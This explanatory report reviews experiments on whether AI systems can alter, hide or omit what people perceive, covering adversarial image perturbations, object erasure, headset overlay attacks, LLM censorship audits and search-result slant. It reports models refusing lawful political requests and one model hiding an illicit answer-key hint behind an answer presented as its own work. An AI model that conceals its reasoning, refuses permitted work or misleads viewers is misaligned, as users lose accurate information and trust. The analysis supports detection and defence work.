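| Experiment | Change per number (of 255 levels) | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest cap | At most 2 | Unlimited | 52% made the predicted choice (chance 50%) |
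| Elsayed and colleagues | At most 32 | 63–71 ms | More errors than with a flipped perturbation |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ordinary network | About 20 on average | 200 ms | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues, resistant network | About 20 on average | 200 ms | 60% named the target animal (chance 11%) |

If most people call an altered picture of a dog a bird, the alteration has changed what they see, but it is less clear that it has fooled them. The software may simply have drawn a bird over the dog. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem about their own pictures, and could answer that people given more time still saw the original animal. That answer is harder to give when 90% of reports have changed and extra viewing time hardly helps people see the original.

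The experiment also doesn't show that the changes went unnoticed. Participants saw one picture at a time and named the animal, so someone could have answered "bird" while thinking that the picture looked very odd. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports a pilot test in which a change of size 5 was too faint for people to notice. A budget of 30 is six times as large. The two studies used different pictures and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the dramatic results come from changes well above size 5, the only size here that researchers checked for visibility in this way.

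The same technique can make pictures easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used it to strengthen the features of the correct category, for example by enlarging the distinctive wing spots of a moth. They trained beginners to classify moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, starting with easy, enhanced pictures and gradually moving to harder, less altered ones. On new, unaltered pictures, these learners beat chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than a control group's. Some of this improvement came from choosing easier pictures at the start.

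### Steering brain cells and dividing viewers

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that supports object recognition. On one day they used electrodes implanted there in three macaques to record responses to more than 10,000 pictures. Overnight they fitted a resistant network to predict the activity at about ten recording sites. The next day they showed the monkeys new pictures that software had altered to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others.

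One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to unaltered pictures, and 514 times a second on average in response to altered ones. Across experiments that targeted combinations of sites, the intended change averaged about two thirds of the normal range of activity and was 2.6 times as large as the unintended changes. Lowering activity worked less well than raising it.

The researchers describe the changes to the pictures as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye. They tested no human viewers and did not measure what the monkeys perceived. They suggest that augmented-reality glasses might one day deliver such changes to people. That would be hard to do secretly because the network had to learn from electrodes in each animal's brain. The glasses would also have to compute a new change with almost every glance, since no single change worked on every picture.

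In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for pictures that different people see differently. They generated images of handwritten digits that lay between two categories, including some that one network classified as a 3 and another as a 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, and for almost 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits.

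The researchers then fitted a network to each participant, and it predicted that person's answers about 5% more accurately than a network fitted to the whole group. They used pairs of these personal networks to generate digits meant to make two particular people disagree, and report that these digits worked better than a random baseline. The study suggests that software could fit a distortion to an individual, given several hundred of that person's answers (about 475 per participant here), although the digits were visibly ambiguous and were not made by altering real pictures.

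### Reasons for doubt

A person can give the same answer as a fooled machine without being fooled. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people strange patterns that a network had classified as everyday objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When asked to pick the network's label from two options, they were right 74% of the time. In another experiment, participants saw handwritten digits with altered pixels and had to guess which wrong digit the machine had read, and 89% of them did better than chance.

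Someone who sees a 4 and works out that the machine classified it as a 7 has understood the alteration. Many of these pictures looked odd, with up to 14% of a digit's pixels changed, and Veerabadran and colleagues used much fainter changes partly for that reason. Even so, when larger changes were allowed, some of their participants may have noticed a cat-like contour and chosen accordingly. A forced-choice test cannot distinguish this from an influence that people are unaware of.

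There is also doubt about how well resistant networks match human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such networks using 1,008 software-generated pictures designed to make two networks disagree. One might give high probability to "lion", for instance, and the other to "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures aimed at it, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted the same choices 85% to 87% of the time.

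The researchers were looking for disagreement, so they were likely to find some. But 17 other resistant networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people only 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Networks that were more resistant did not match people any better.

This doesn't overturn the 2023 results, which came from human answers. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images close to natural photographs, and their own pictures were not limited to such images. A network can share some of people's sensitivities and still have different category boundaries. Anyone hoping to manipulate viewers would therefore have to test their pictures on people, because a picture that fools a network may not fool them.

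### What a defender could measure

None of these studies reports a case of anyone using such perturbations on people outside an experiment. Such use would require little computing power, since Gaziv and colleagues needed at most five minutes on one graphics processor to alter 100 pictures. But the faint changes that might escape notice have little effect, and anyone willing to make a visible change has simpler tools. For example, a propagandist who wants a politician to look ill-tempered can darken her face in ordinary editing software, and most viewers will never see the original.

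A defender who has the original can subtract one picture from the other to measure the change. Without the original, the defender can run the picture through several ordinary classifiers. These react strongly to changes that hardly affect people, so if they all label an obvious omelette a cat, someone may have altered the picture. An attacker who expects this check could try to design a change that passes it.

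Measuring the effect on people takes far more work. A researcher needs about 4,900 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 52%, compared with 50% by chance, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a bias of 56% takes about 540. No individual viewer could discover such a bias from their own experience.

Finding out whether people notice the change takes a separate test, in which they see the original and the altered picture and say which is which. Running this test and the test of influence on the same pictures, with changes of different sizes, would show how much influence remains once a change is too faint to notice. Whether people notice also matters legally, because the European Union bans some techniques that work below a person's awareness.

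## Can an AI system hide what is in front of someone's eyes?

In experiments, it can. When viewers were shown two photographs and asked which one software had removed something from, about a fifth chose the wrong one. Mixed reality headsets, which show wearers their real surroundings with virtual objects added, have kept most people from finding a waste bin they needed. In one experiment, a headset replaced the whole view and nobody noticed.

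### Erasing things from photographs

People have been removing rivals from the historical record since ancient Egypt, but it used to take skill and time. *Human Detection of Machine-Manipulated Media* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes software that removes objects from images almost instantly. One neural network finds the chosen object, such as a person or a dog, and outlines it. A second fills the hole with invented background.

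The researchers put the software on a website called Deep Angel, which 110,000 people visited between August 2018 and May 2019. Visitors could look at two photographs and guess which one had something removed. The site then showed them the answer and offered another pair. Visitors made 242,216 guesses from 16,542 IP addresses, and 86% of the guesses were correct. Among people who saw at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78% on the first pair to 88% on the tenth. Ten pairs took them a little over a minute.

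Under the bell-curve assumption, people with the same skill would score about 71% and 80% on single pictures. Visitors also knew they were looking for a fake, as participants did in most of the experiments on generated faces.

It's also unclear what visitors learned. The two photographs in each pair showed different scenes, and the altered ones had been submitted by visitors, while the others came from a standard research dataset. People may have learned which sort of photograph was likely to be altered without getting better at seeing the alteration. Groh and colleagues similarly suggest that visitors may have learned to recognise the kind of scene where the software worked best, with small objects against natural, uncluttered backgrounds.

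Groh and colleagues argue that seeing manipulated pictures prepares people for later ones, so keeping generation tools from the public could leave people unprepared. But their visitors practised and were tested on pictures made by the same software. In the later experiments on generated faces, training that covered several generators had mixed results.

The Deep Angel figures come from 2018 software, so they are a poor guide to current editing tools. The website's best removals give some idea of what better tools might do. On pictures that an outside rater judged free of obvious flaws, visitors' accuracy started at 75% and reached 83% by the tenth pair, compared with 82% and 94% on the flawed ones. Nearly all of a photograph with one object removed is still real, so the viewer has only the filled patch to go on, without the overall polish that gives away some generated faces.

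### How a headset can hide things

Someone wearing an Apple Vision Pro or a Meta Quest 3 sees the room on screens. Cameras film the surroundings, apps supply virtual objects, and a part of the operating system called the compositor combines them into one picture. (Glasses with transparent lenses let the wearer see the room directly and mostly add light to it, which makes it harder for them to hide things.)

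Augmented-reality software can keep a wearer from noticing a real object in three ways. It can draw a virtual object over the real one, distract the wearer with something else, or replace the camera picture altogether. An ordinary app can do the first two with the permissions it needs for legitimate work. Even an honest developer could release such an app, because the harmful code could come in a component bought from another company.

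### Covering an object

*Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell virtual objects from physical ones while doing ordinary tasks. The 26 participants, aged 20 to 38, wore an Apple Vision Pro and believed they were evaluating helpful apps.

One app gave participants a list of chores for tidying a desk. It also drew virtual flowers on the waste bin, virtual pens and scissors in a water cup, and virtual fruit in a file tray. Twenty-two participants concluded that the bin wasn't there and gave up on the chore that needed it. Seventeen did the same with the cup, and seven with the tray.

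Eleven of them said they could tell that the flowers were virtual. They assumed that the whole flowerpot was virtual too, so they never considered that there might be a real object underneath.

In another task, the researchers placed three virtual copies of building blocks among real ones. Touching a copy started an advertisement. All 26 participants touched at least one, and 22 did so at least once because they thought it was real. Between tasks, 23 walked around virtual obstacles such as a folding table, although only three believed the obstacles were physical. One of the others said they did so because an obstacle might be hiding something real.

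A fourth task put virtual designs on pairs of identical products, and for each pair the researchers classed at least 22 people's choices as influenced by the designs. That count overstates how many people the app steered. With the T-shirts, for example, 19 people favoured the more expensive shirt with the Nike logo, but the researchers also counted three people who did not favour it as influenced.

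Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100%, but that range leaves out the cup (65%) and the tray (27%). They also conclude that the most effective attacks were the hardest to detect, which doesn't fit their results well. The attack with the blocks worked on every participant at least once, yet participants rated that task among the least plausible, and most people who avoided the obstacles knew they were virtual.

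The study had no comparison group without the disguises. The researchers assume that nobody would have given up on a visible bin, which seems reasonable, although the headset's imperfect camera picture might have made a few objects hard to recognise anyway. They also modelled and positioned the copied blocks by hand. AI would matter most for doing this automatically in an unfamiliar room, which would require software that recognises and reconstructs objects as the wearer looks at them.

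When participants noticed something odd, none of them first suspected that somebody had attacked the app. They blamed bugs, the app's design or the experiment, possibly because the researchers had told them they were testing apps. Participants found touch more reliable than sight for checking whether something was real. Touch helps when a block looks suspicious, but people seldom touch something that looks like an ordinary flowerpot to check whether it is actually a bin.

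### Drawing attention elsewhere

A headset app can also distract the wearer from an object that stays in full view. *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studied 21 people who wore a headset while working at a real computer. In one task, participants had to click as soon as a red box on the monitor turned green. The headset sometimes showed a second, virtual box, which was partly transparent and slightly offset so that the real one remained visible.

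In the table, a click is late if it was more than two standard deviations slower than the group's average in an earlier round, when participants wore the headset but saw nothing virtual.

| Real box | Virtual box | Clicked too early | Late among valid clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | 15 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Red | Red | 6 of 21 | 13 of 15 |
| Green | Red | Not possible | 16 of 21 |
| Green | Green | Not possible | 14 of 21 |
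| Either | None, same round | 0 of 84 | 33 of 84 |
| Either | None, earlier round | 0 of 168 | 10 of 168 |

A virtual box slowed most people even when it was the right colour, so it could do harm without misleading them. In the same round, people were also late on 39% of the clicks when no virtual box appeared. They seem to have become cautious after the first surprise, which probably also explains some of the delay in the other rows. All participants saw the boxes in the same order, and none saw harmless virtual content for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hostile content from that of any unexpected content.

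Another task was closer to suppression. Participants counted the red cards in a series of 28 virtual playing cards, each shown for one second. After 15 seconds, the real monitor behind the cards displayed the message "If you see this message, raise your hand immediately." The message grew more conspicuous until it filled the screen and the background flashed in different colours.

Of the 21 people, two raised a hand at once, six did so as the message became more visible, and 13 responded only after the cards had gone. Those 13 included ten of the 16 people told to stay aware of their surroundings and three of the five who weren't. These groups are too small to show whether the advice helped. The researchers didn't run the task without cards, because that would have given away its purpose, so nobody knows how soon people would otherwise have seen the message. The result is still consistent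 with the gorilla experiment.

In interviews afterwards, 14 of 20 people said they at first took the strange boxes and sounds for glitches. Some thought the app was trying to help them. Ten guessed that the interference might be a deliberate part of the study, and two worked out its full purpose. Cheng and colleagues found that the interference affected even those two. They point out that real glitches are common enough in mixed reality that users can mistake an attack for one.

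### Replacing the whole view

*SwitchAR* (Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer, 2025) replaces a headset's camera picture with a three-dimensional reconstruction of the real surroundings. The system builds the reconstruction first, then switches to it while the person is wearing the headset, changes something, and later switches back. For example, it can turn the scene slightly more or less than the wearer turns, which can steer a person who is walking. The method relies on inattentional blindness and change blindness to keep the switch from being obvious.

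None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the manipulation that followed. The researchers then told the participants that a manipulation had taken place and repeated the test. The participants still couldn't detect the switch, which is stronger evidence than the first run because they now had a reason to look for it.

The sample was only 20 people, though, so even if one user in seven could notice the switch, there would be about a 5% chance that nobody in the study would. Wombacher and colleagues were also trying to adapt a useful virtual reality technique to a view of the real world, and they did not test whether people would notice if an object had been left out of the reconstruction. In principle, a wearer looking at a reconstruction made ten minutes ago would not see somebody who had come in since.

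### Real cases

None of the papers on these experiments describes anyone using a headset to hide something from a victim outside a laboratory. Cheng and colleagues mention injuries and even deaths connected with games such as *Pokémon Go*, which places virtual creatures in real streets, but nobody designed the game to deceive its players. The lack of cases may be partly because there are few potential victims, since the technology, as heise's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* notes, has not yet entered most people's daily lives. An attack that its victims took for a glitch would also probably go unrecorded.

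### Predicting what a wearer will miss

A device that knew which objects its wearer was likely to overlook could highlight them or clear away distractions. Dirksen, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this in *Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security*, using data from four earlier experiments in which people wearing headsets hunted for gems. The participants answered 1,152 questions about whether they had seen particular objects. In one experiment, only 17% remembered a real billboard, while everyone remembered some of the virtual objects. Individual scores ranged from 6% to 100%.

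The main model uses features of the object, the scene and the user to estimate the probability that the user will recall the object. It accounted for about 25% of the variation in recall. Some of that comes from a feature that only indicates whether the data came from the fourth experiment, in which people remembered least.

The accuracy figures look better than they are. In the first experiment, the model was right 88.9% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.941. F1 combines precision P (the share of objects predicted to be recalled that people did recall) with coverage C (the share of recalled objects that the model predicted correctly):

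F1 = 2PC / (P + C)

If people recalled 88.9% of the objects, a model that always predicted "recalled" would have a P of 0.889 and a C of 1. Its F1 would be 0.941, the same as the reported score. The tested model may therefore have identified almost none of the forgotten objects, which are the ones a defence has to find.

F1 scores were 0.863 in the second experiment and 0.785 in the third. In the fourth, people forgot 63% of the objects, so always predicting "forgotten" would have been 63% accurate. The best of the three models that Dirksen and colleagues compared was 65% accurate.

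The models also predict what people remember, which is only an indirect measure of attention, since someone can notice a billboard and forget it. None of the four experiments included an attacker. In practice, such a defence would depend on the device's sensors and its ability to recognise what is in the scene, because it can't highlight an object it hasn't recognised. The wearer would also have to trust the highlighting, which is itself a virtual overlay that directs attention.

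### Checking overlays against the camera

Another defence compares the camera picture with what the wearer sees. Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025), in *ViDDAR*, built a system that uses vision-language models, which are AI models that can answer questions about pictures. It subtracts one picture from the other to find the virtual content and identifies the important real objects in the scene. It raises an alarm if the virtual content covers too much of one of them:

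covered pixels of the object ≥ α × all pixels of the object

If a virtual arrow covers 1,200 of a stop sign's 2,000 pixels and the threshold α is 0.5, the system reports an obstruction. Deciding which objects are important is the difficult part. For example, a stop sign matters at a junction, but not when it is for sale in a shop.

The system detected obstructions with up to 92.15% accuracy in 533 milliseconds, enough time to walk about 75 centimetres at an ordinary pace. It was less accurate (82.46%) and much slower at detecting overlays that change what an object seems to be, such as a virtual plant that makes a smart speaker look like a flowerpot. Detecting these took 9.62 seconds, enough time to walk more than 13 metres.

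ViDDAR counts an overlay as this second kind of attack only if it fits the object closely, matches its style and misrepresents it, which excludes overlays that look artificial. But an overlay can hide something without looking real, as it did for the people who abandoned the bin after recognising its flowers as virtual. The separate obstruction check might catch such a case if it treated the bin as important.

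Small changes to text can be just as serious. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2025) describes test scenes that change the meaning with as little virtual content as possible. In one, an overlay changes "traces of nuts" on a food label to "traces of milk". Most of these scenes have a harmless counterpart, such as "nut ingredients" in the same place and lettering, so a checker can't succeed by flagging every overlay. heise reports that a checker called VIM-Sense, which combines image and text recognition, caught almost 89% of the manipulations in a test. The report gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because most overlays in daily use would be harmless.

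These comparisons depend on an unaltered camera image. If malicious software supplies the supposedly raw image, both images can contain the same deception. A checker would miss a system like SwitchAR if it received the reconstruction instead of the camera feed, but the true feed should make such a system much easier to detect.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models as checkers that see only the combined view. The test used 312 short videos recorded with a Quest 3. In half of them, two virtual items contradicted each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside text saying that the restroom was on the right. The models understood such contradictions reasonably well but had room for improvement, and it was hard to combine accuracy with speed.

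A checker of this kind doesn't need the raw picture, but Xiu and colleagues assume that the cameras, sensors, operating system and compositor can all be trusted, and that nobody has tampered with the cloud service running the model. The method also looks only for conflicts between virtual items, so it would miss a single virtual box placed over a warning sign with nothing else on display to contradict it.

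### Limits built into the device

The operating system could block certain overlays before they appear. Arya, a research system discussed by Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova and by Wang and colleagues, uses the device's sensors to identify important real objects, including people and road signs. If an app tries to cover one, Arya changes or removes the virtual content according to preset rules. Its developers tested this in simulated scenes. The rules protect only the kinds of object they name, and they control where an overlay goes regardless of its meaning. Flowers on a bin would be allowed unless the rules listed bins. This approach also requires the operating system, the sensors and the object-recognition software to be trustworthy.

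Wang and colleagues propose that the operating system should also record whether each object in view came from the room or from an app. Always marking every virtual object would spoil games and films, so they suggest clearer boundaries for work and looser ones for entertainment. Of their 26 participants, 18 supported this approach. The system could also require confirmation before an action with serious consequences. An app would have to compromise the operating system to remove these safeguards. The researchers have not tested how well the safeguards would work.

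The simplest proposal is a control that turns off everything virtual. Cheng and colleagues compare it to pressing control-alt-delete on a computer, and heise calls it a "reality button". The operating system would have to handle it, because a malicious app could respond to its own button by showing another false view. On a headset with screens, the wearer would still be relying on the cameras, and could be sure only by taking the headset off. People would also need a reason to press the button, and only one of the 20 people in the first SwitchAR test noticed anything that might have given them a reason.

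## Can people tell when an AI system leaves information out?

Usually they can't, unless they already know what is missing. In experiments with slanted search results, the share of people who showed any awareness of the slant ranged from 0.5% to 38%. Researchers can find omissions in chatbot answers by comparing many answers with each other or with a list of facts.

Suppose historians agree on ten facts about a protest, and a chatbot correctly gives six of them when asked about it. The answer's *coverage* is 60%. To the reader, it looks just like a complete account of a protest with only six known facts.

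Low coverage can have several causes. The software may refuse to discuss the protest, which the reader can see. It may leave out facts that it could have given, which is omission in the strict sense. It may give short answers on every subject, which is usually not an attempt to hide anything. Or its training material may never have contained the facts. That gap may itself result from censorship, because censors who remove reports from the web also keep them out of the text that developers later collect for training.

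The choice of facts can give a clue. Suppose five of the ten facts embarrass the government, and the answer contains the five harmless ones and only one of the others. A random choice of six facts would produce this split about once in 42 tries. But chatbots don't choose at random, and one that tends to include dates and places rather than disputed details could produce the same pattern. A researcher could compare the answer with the chatbot's description of a similar protest in another country.

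### How auditors look for missing facts

A reference list like the historians' is the most direct way to find omissions, though it can only reveal missing facts that somebody thought to list. Auditors can also ask several language models (the software behind chatbots) the same question, or ask one model in several languages. If most models mention a massacre and one doesn't, the fact was available to developers, but the model that omits it may just be weaker.

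Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some developers make this text visible. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, it was available to the model when it answered. Auditors can also train a copy of a model to answer more freely. If the copy then gives a fact that the extra training didn't supply, the original probably contained it too. But if the copy still refuses, the information may still be there. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites work in which refusals in line with Chinese Communist Party policy persisted even in "decensored" versions of models.

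### DeepSeek and other models made in China

Chinese regulations that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere, generally asking each question in 100 separate conversations. Many questions were about events that censors had removed from social media or people whose Wikipedia pages they had blocked.

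When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No other model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

Pan and Xu checked for innocent causes using 30 less sensitive questions from the same set. The two groups of models gave answers of similar length to these questions, and the gap in refusals was much smaller, so a general habit of brevity can't explain the results. Asking in English instead of Chinese changed each model's refusal rate by much less than the difference between the two groups, so gaps in Chinese-language training material are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

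When a model gives a wrong answer, it is harder to rule out ignorance as the cause. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key components of the correct one. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models tested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Censorship could have caused that answer, but the model may also have lacked the information and made something up.

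The omission was clearer in a Chinese model's answer about internet censorship. It described the government as managing the internet in accordance with the law and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Pan and Xu's measure catches only answers that miss the main point, so an answer with six of ten relevant facts would normally pass. Their reference list also goes out of date, since they wrote the questions in June 2023 and DeepSeek's answers date from 2025.

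Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 shows with the answers it gives. They asked the model to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. Twelve requests produced an error message or a blank. For 72 others, words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none of them appeared in the answer. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage and the riot at the US Capitol.

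Because the model had just written about the topic, this test rules out ignorance better than a count of refusals does. But 20 comparison topics are too few. Even if answers on every subject lost all their keywords 11% of the time, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing no case among the 20. The comparison topics also had nothing to do with China, so the test doesn't cleanly separate sensitive subjects from Chinese ones. However, Qiu and colleagues report that none of the 37 Chinese topics on technology, science, the environment and rural life showed either problem.

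The keyword test is also a crude measure of omission. It would count a polite apology that used none of the topic's words as one of the 72, although any reader would recognise the apology as a refusal. It would miss an answer that kept the keywords but left out the death toll.

To find what R1 left out of its answers, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared the resulting text with R1's actual answer. Words such as "transparency" and "oversight" were less common in the actual answers. So were "comment", "objective" and "dimension", which sound more like notes on how to write an answer than like censored facts. The second model may have copied some of this planning language, so the differences in wording probably reflect both suppression and ordinary editing.

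Sometimes there is no reasoning to compare. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that when a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 refused a question, its reasoning was often empty. When the researchers forced the model to leave its reasoning empty on 100 other questions, it refused only three, so empty reasoning alone did not seem to cause the refusals.

A company could also censor output outside the model, by filtering it on its website or API. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its output. This suggests that the censorship is in the model itself, so someone who runs a copy on their own computer may encounter the same omissions.

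### Changing only the country

The best way to control for a model's ignorance or brevity is to make the same request about a different place. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as drafting a criticism of a policy or organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often models refused outright when asked in English.

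| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed to official channels. Inability doesn't explain the difference, because Kimi had planned the Canadian petition. Nor does a general tendency to give short answers, which would have affected both responses.

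The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people (60%) than when it only expressed an opinion (33%), even when the activity supported the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern among Chinese censors, who worry more about collective action than about criticism. Still, the models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

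When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models often deflected by recommending official channels or qualifying their advice so heavily that it was little help. Deflections made up 23% of answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Outright refusals depended much less on the country than they had in English, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have overestimated how open the models were in Chinese. Users could easily make the same mistake, since a deflection looks like an answer.

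Something similar may be happening with models that interpret images, judging by *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026). If developers replace refusals with reframed answers, they remove the one sign of suppression that every user can see.

But the experiment measured willingness to help, and a model that won't plan a petition in Beijing might still give a full account of past protests there. The experiment also can't show that regulation caused the pattern. When Liu and colleagues instead compared Chinese and American models on harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra refusals were more concentrated on political requests, by 18 percentage points. This difference was not statistically significant, and it vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Comparisons between countries can depend heavily on which models an auditor chooses.

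### Models made elsewhere

The American models in the table also refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China and almost none of the others. Their developers may have made them cautious about requests that could put a user in danger, or the models may have picked up this tendency from Chinese text. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Chinese text is a plausible route because developers everywhere train on material from the web. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that state-controlled media appear in training data and can make a model more favourable to the leaders and institutions those media promote. Fortune (2026) reports on this and other research but notes that the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

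Researchers have looked for censorship in AI systems by comparing answers in simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China, with answers in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. It used a program that was 91% accurate at telling sanitised text from other text. Such a program will label some uncensored answers as sanitised, so the number of flagged answers is weak evidence of censorship without a comparison such as the one between scripts.

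Non-Chinese models also leave information out of their answers that appears in their reasoning, including on subjects other than politics. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) added hints to test questions, including one that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned this hint in its reasoning and then presented the answer as if it had worked it out independently. Its reported suppression rate on such hints was 93.0%, compared with 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1. An auditor who finds political facts in a model's reasoning but not in its answers therefore needs to know how much that model leaves out on other subjects.

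All the political audits described here used subjects that matter to Chinese censors, so they can't show whether American models leave out facts that would embarrass American companies or officials. A fair test would need a reference list of such facts and the same country swaps, with models from several countries answering every version.

### What readers notice

The audits examined software, so they don't show whether readers would have noticed the gaps. The closest evidence comes from experiments on search engines, in which no pages were missing but some were much easier to find than others.

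This research began with *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), by the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson. Epstein (2023) reprints the paper in *America's Digital Shield*, as part of his testimony to the US Senate. It reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the basic design, participants read short biographies of two candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine that offered 30 real results. All participants could open every page, but the order differed by group. One group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the rival first, and a third saw a balanced order.

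The slanted rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more. This percentage is relative to the number of people who already favoured the promoted side, so the shift sounds larger than it is. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same method with opinions about AI and reported a shift of 25%. Of the 246 people who saw slanted results, 124 held the promoted opinion before searching and 155 afterwards, a rise from 50% to 63%. The researchers had screened out people with strong views, who would probably have changed their opinions less.

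Few participants in most of these experiments realised that the results were slanted:

| Experiment | People | Showed awareness of the slant |
|---|---|---|
| Indian election, 2014 | More than 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Study across all 50 US states, published 2015 | More than 2,000 | 8.6% |
| Opinions about AI | 246 | 38.2% |
| Similar slant on three online platforms | About 365 | 5.5% |

Epstein and Li say that 38% is typical when nobody has tried to disguise the slant. They asked participants only whether anything had bothered them, because asking directly about bias would have prompted people to report it. Participants who noticed the slant but didn't mind it would have said nothing, so more people may have noticed it than the figures show.

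In the American study, people who recognised the slant shifted further towards the promoted candidate than those who didn't. Noticing it did not necessarily make them easier to persuade, because people who read more of the top-ranked pages would have had both more exposure to the slant and a better chance of noticing it.

In a later experiment by Epstein and Robertson (2016), explicitly warning users that their results were biased reduced the shift from 39.0% to 22.1%, and a stronger alert reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results for the two candidates removed the effect. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) tested such remedies on 3,600 people in 39 countries. A company that slants its results on purpose is unlikely to adopt warnings or alternate its results voluntarily.

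### Summaries and suggested words

Search engines now often place a ready-made answer above the links. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) tested answer boxes placed above slanted results. The shift in votes was 48.7% with a box and 44.1% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. But people shown a box opened an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 for those without one, so they saw less material that might have corrected their impression.

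Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Each kind of summary moved attitudes toward the side it stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group without a summary to about the 60th percentile.

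The attitudes of people who read the two kinds of summary therefore differed by roughly half a standard deviation. Summaries stressing harms also changed people's intentions and their support for policies, while those stressing benefits had no clear effect on either. The summaries stressing benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the topic, who are also the least able to say what a summary has left out.

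Distrusting AI summaries doesn't seem to be enough to protect readers from their influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they trusted user reviews more than AI summaries and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and they affected even some people who had marked them as unhelpful.

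Writing assistants can have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues cite research in which slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' own attitudes towards the view the suggestions favoured. Writers can reject any suggestion, but they don't see the words the software didn't suggest.

### Asking a second system

The simplest check for an ordinary user is to ask another chatbot the same question and look for facts that only one of them mentions. In the protest example, suppose each of two chatbots leaves out four of the ten facts. If their omissions are unrelated, the chance that both omit a given fact is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so together they will mention 8.4 of the ten on average. If both omit the same four facts, together they will still mention only six.

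AI systems are likely to leave out the same information when they have a common source. Two chatbots with different names may run on the same model, or one may have been trained on the other's output. Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China could spread censorship without meaning to by building products on Chinese models. Rival developers may also have trained on much of the same web text, and two services with the same owner may follow the same rules. It therefore helps to choose systems from companies in different countries and to include a source that isn't AI.

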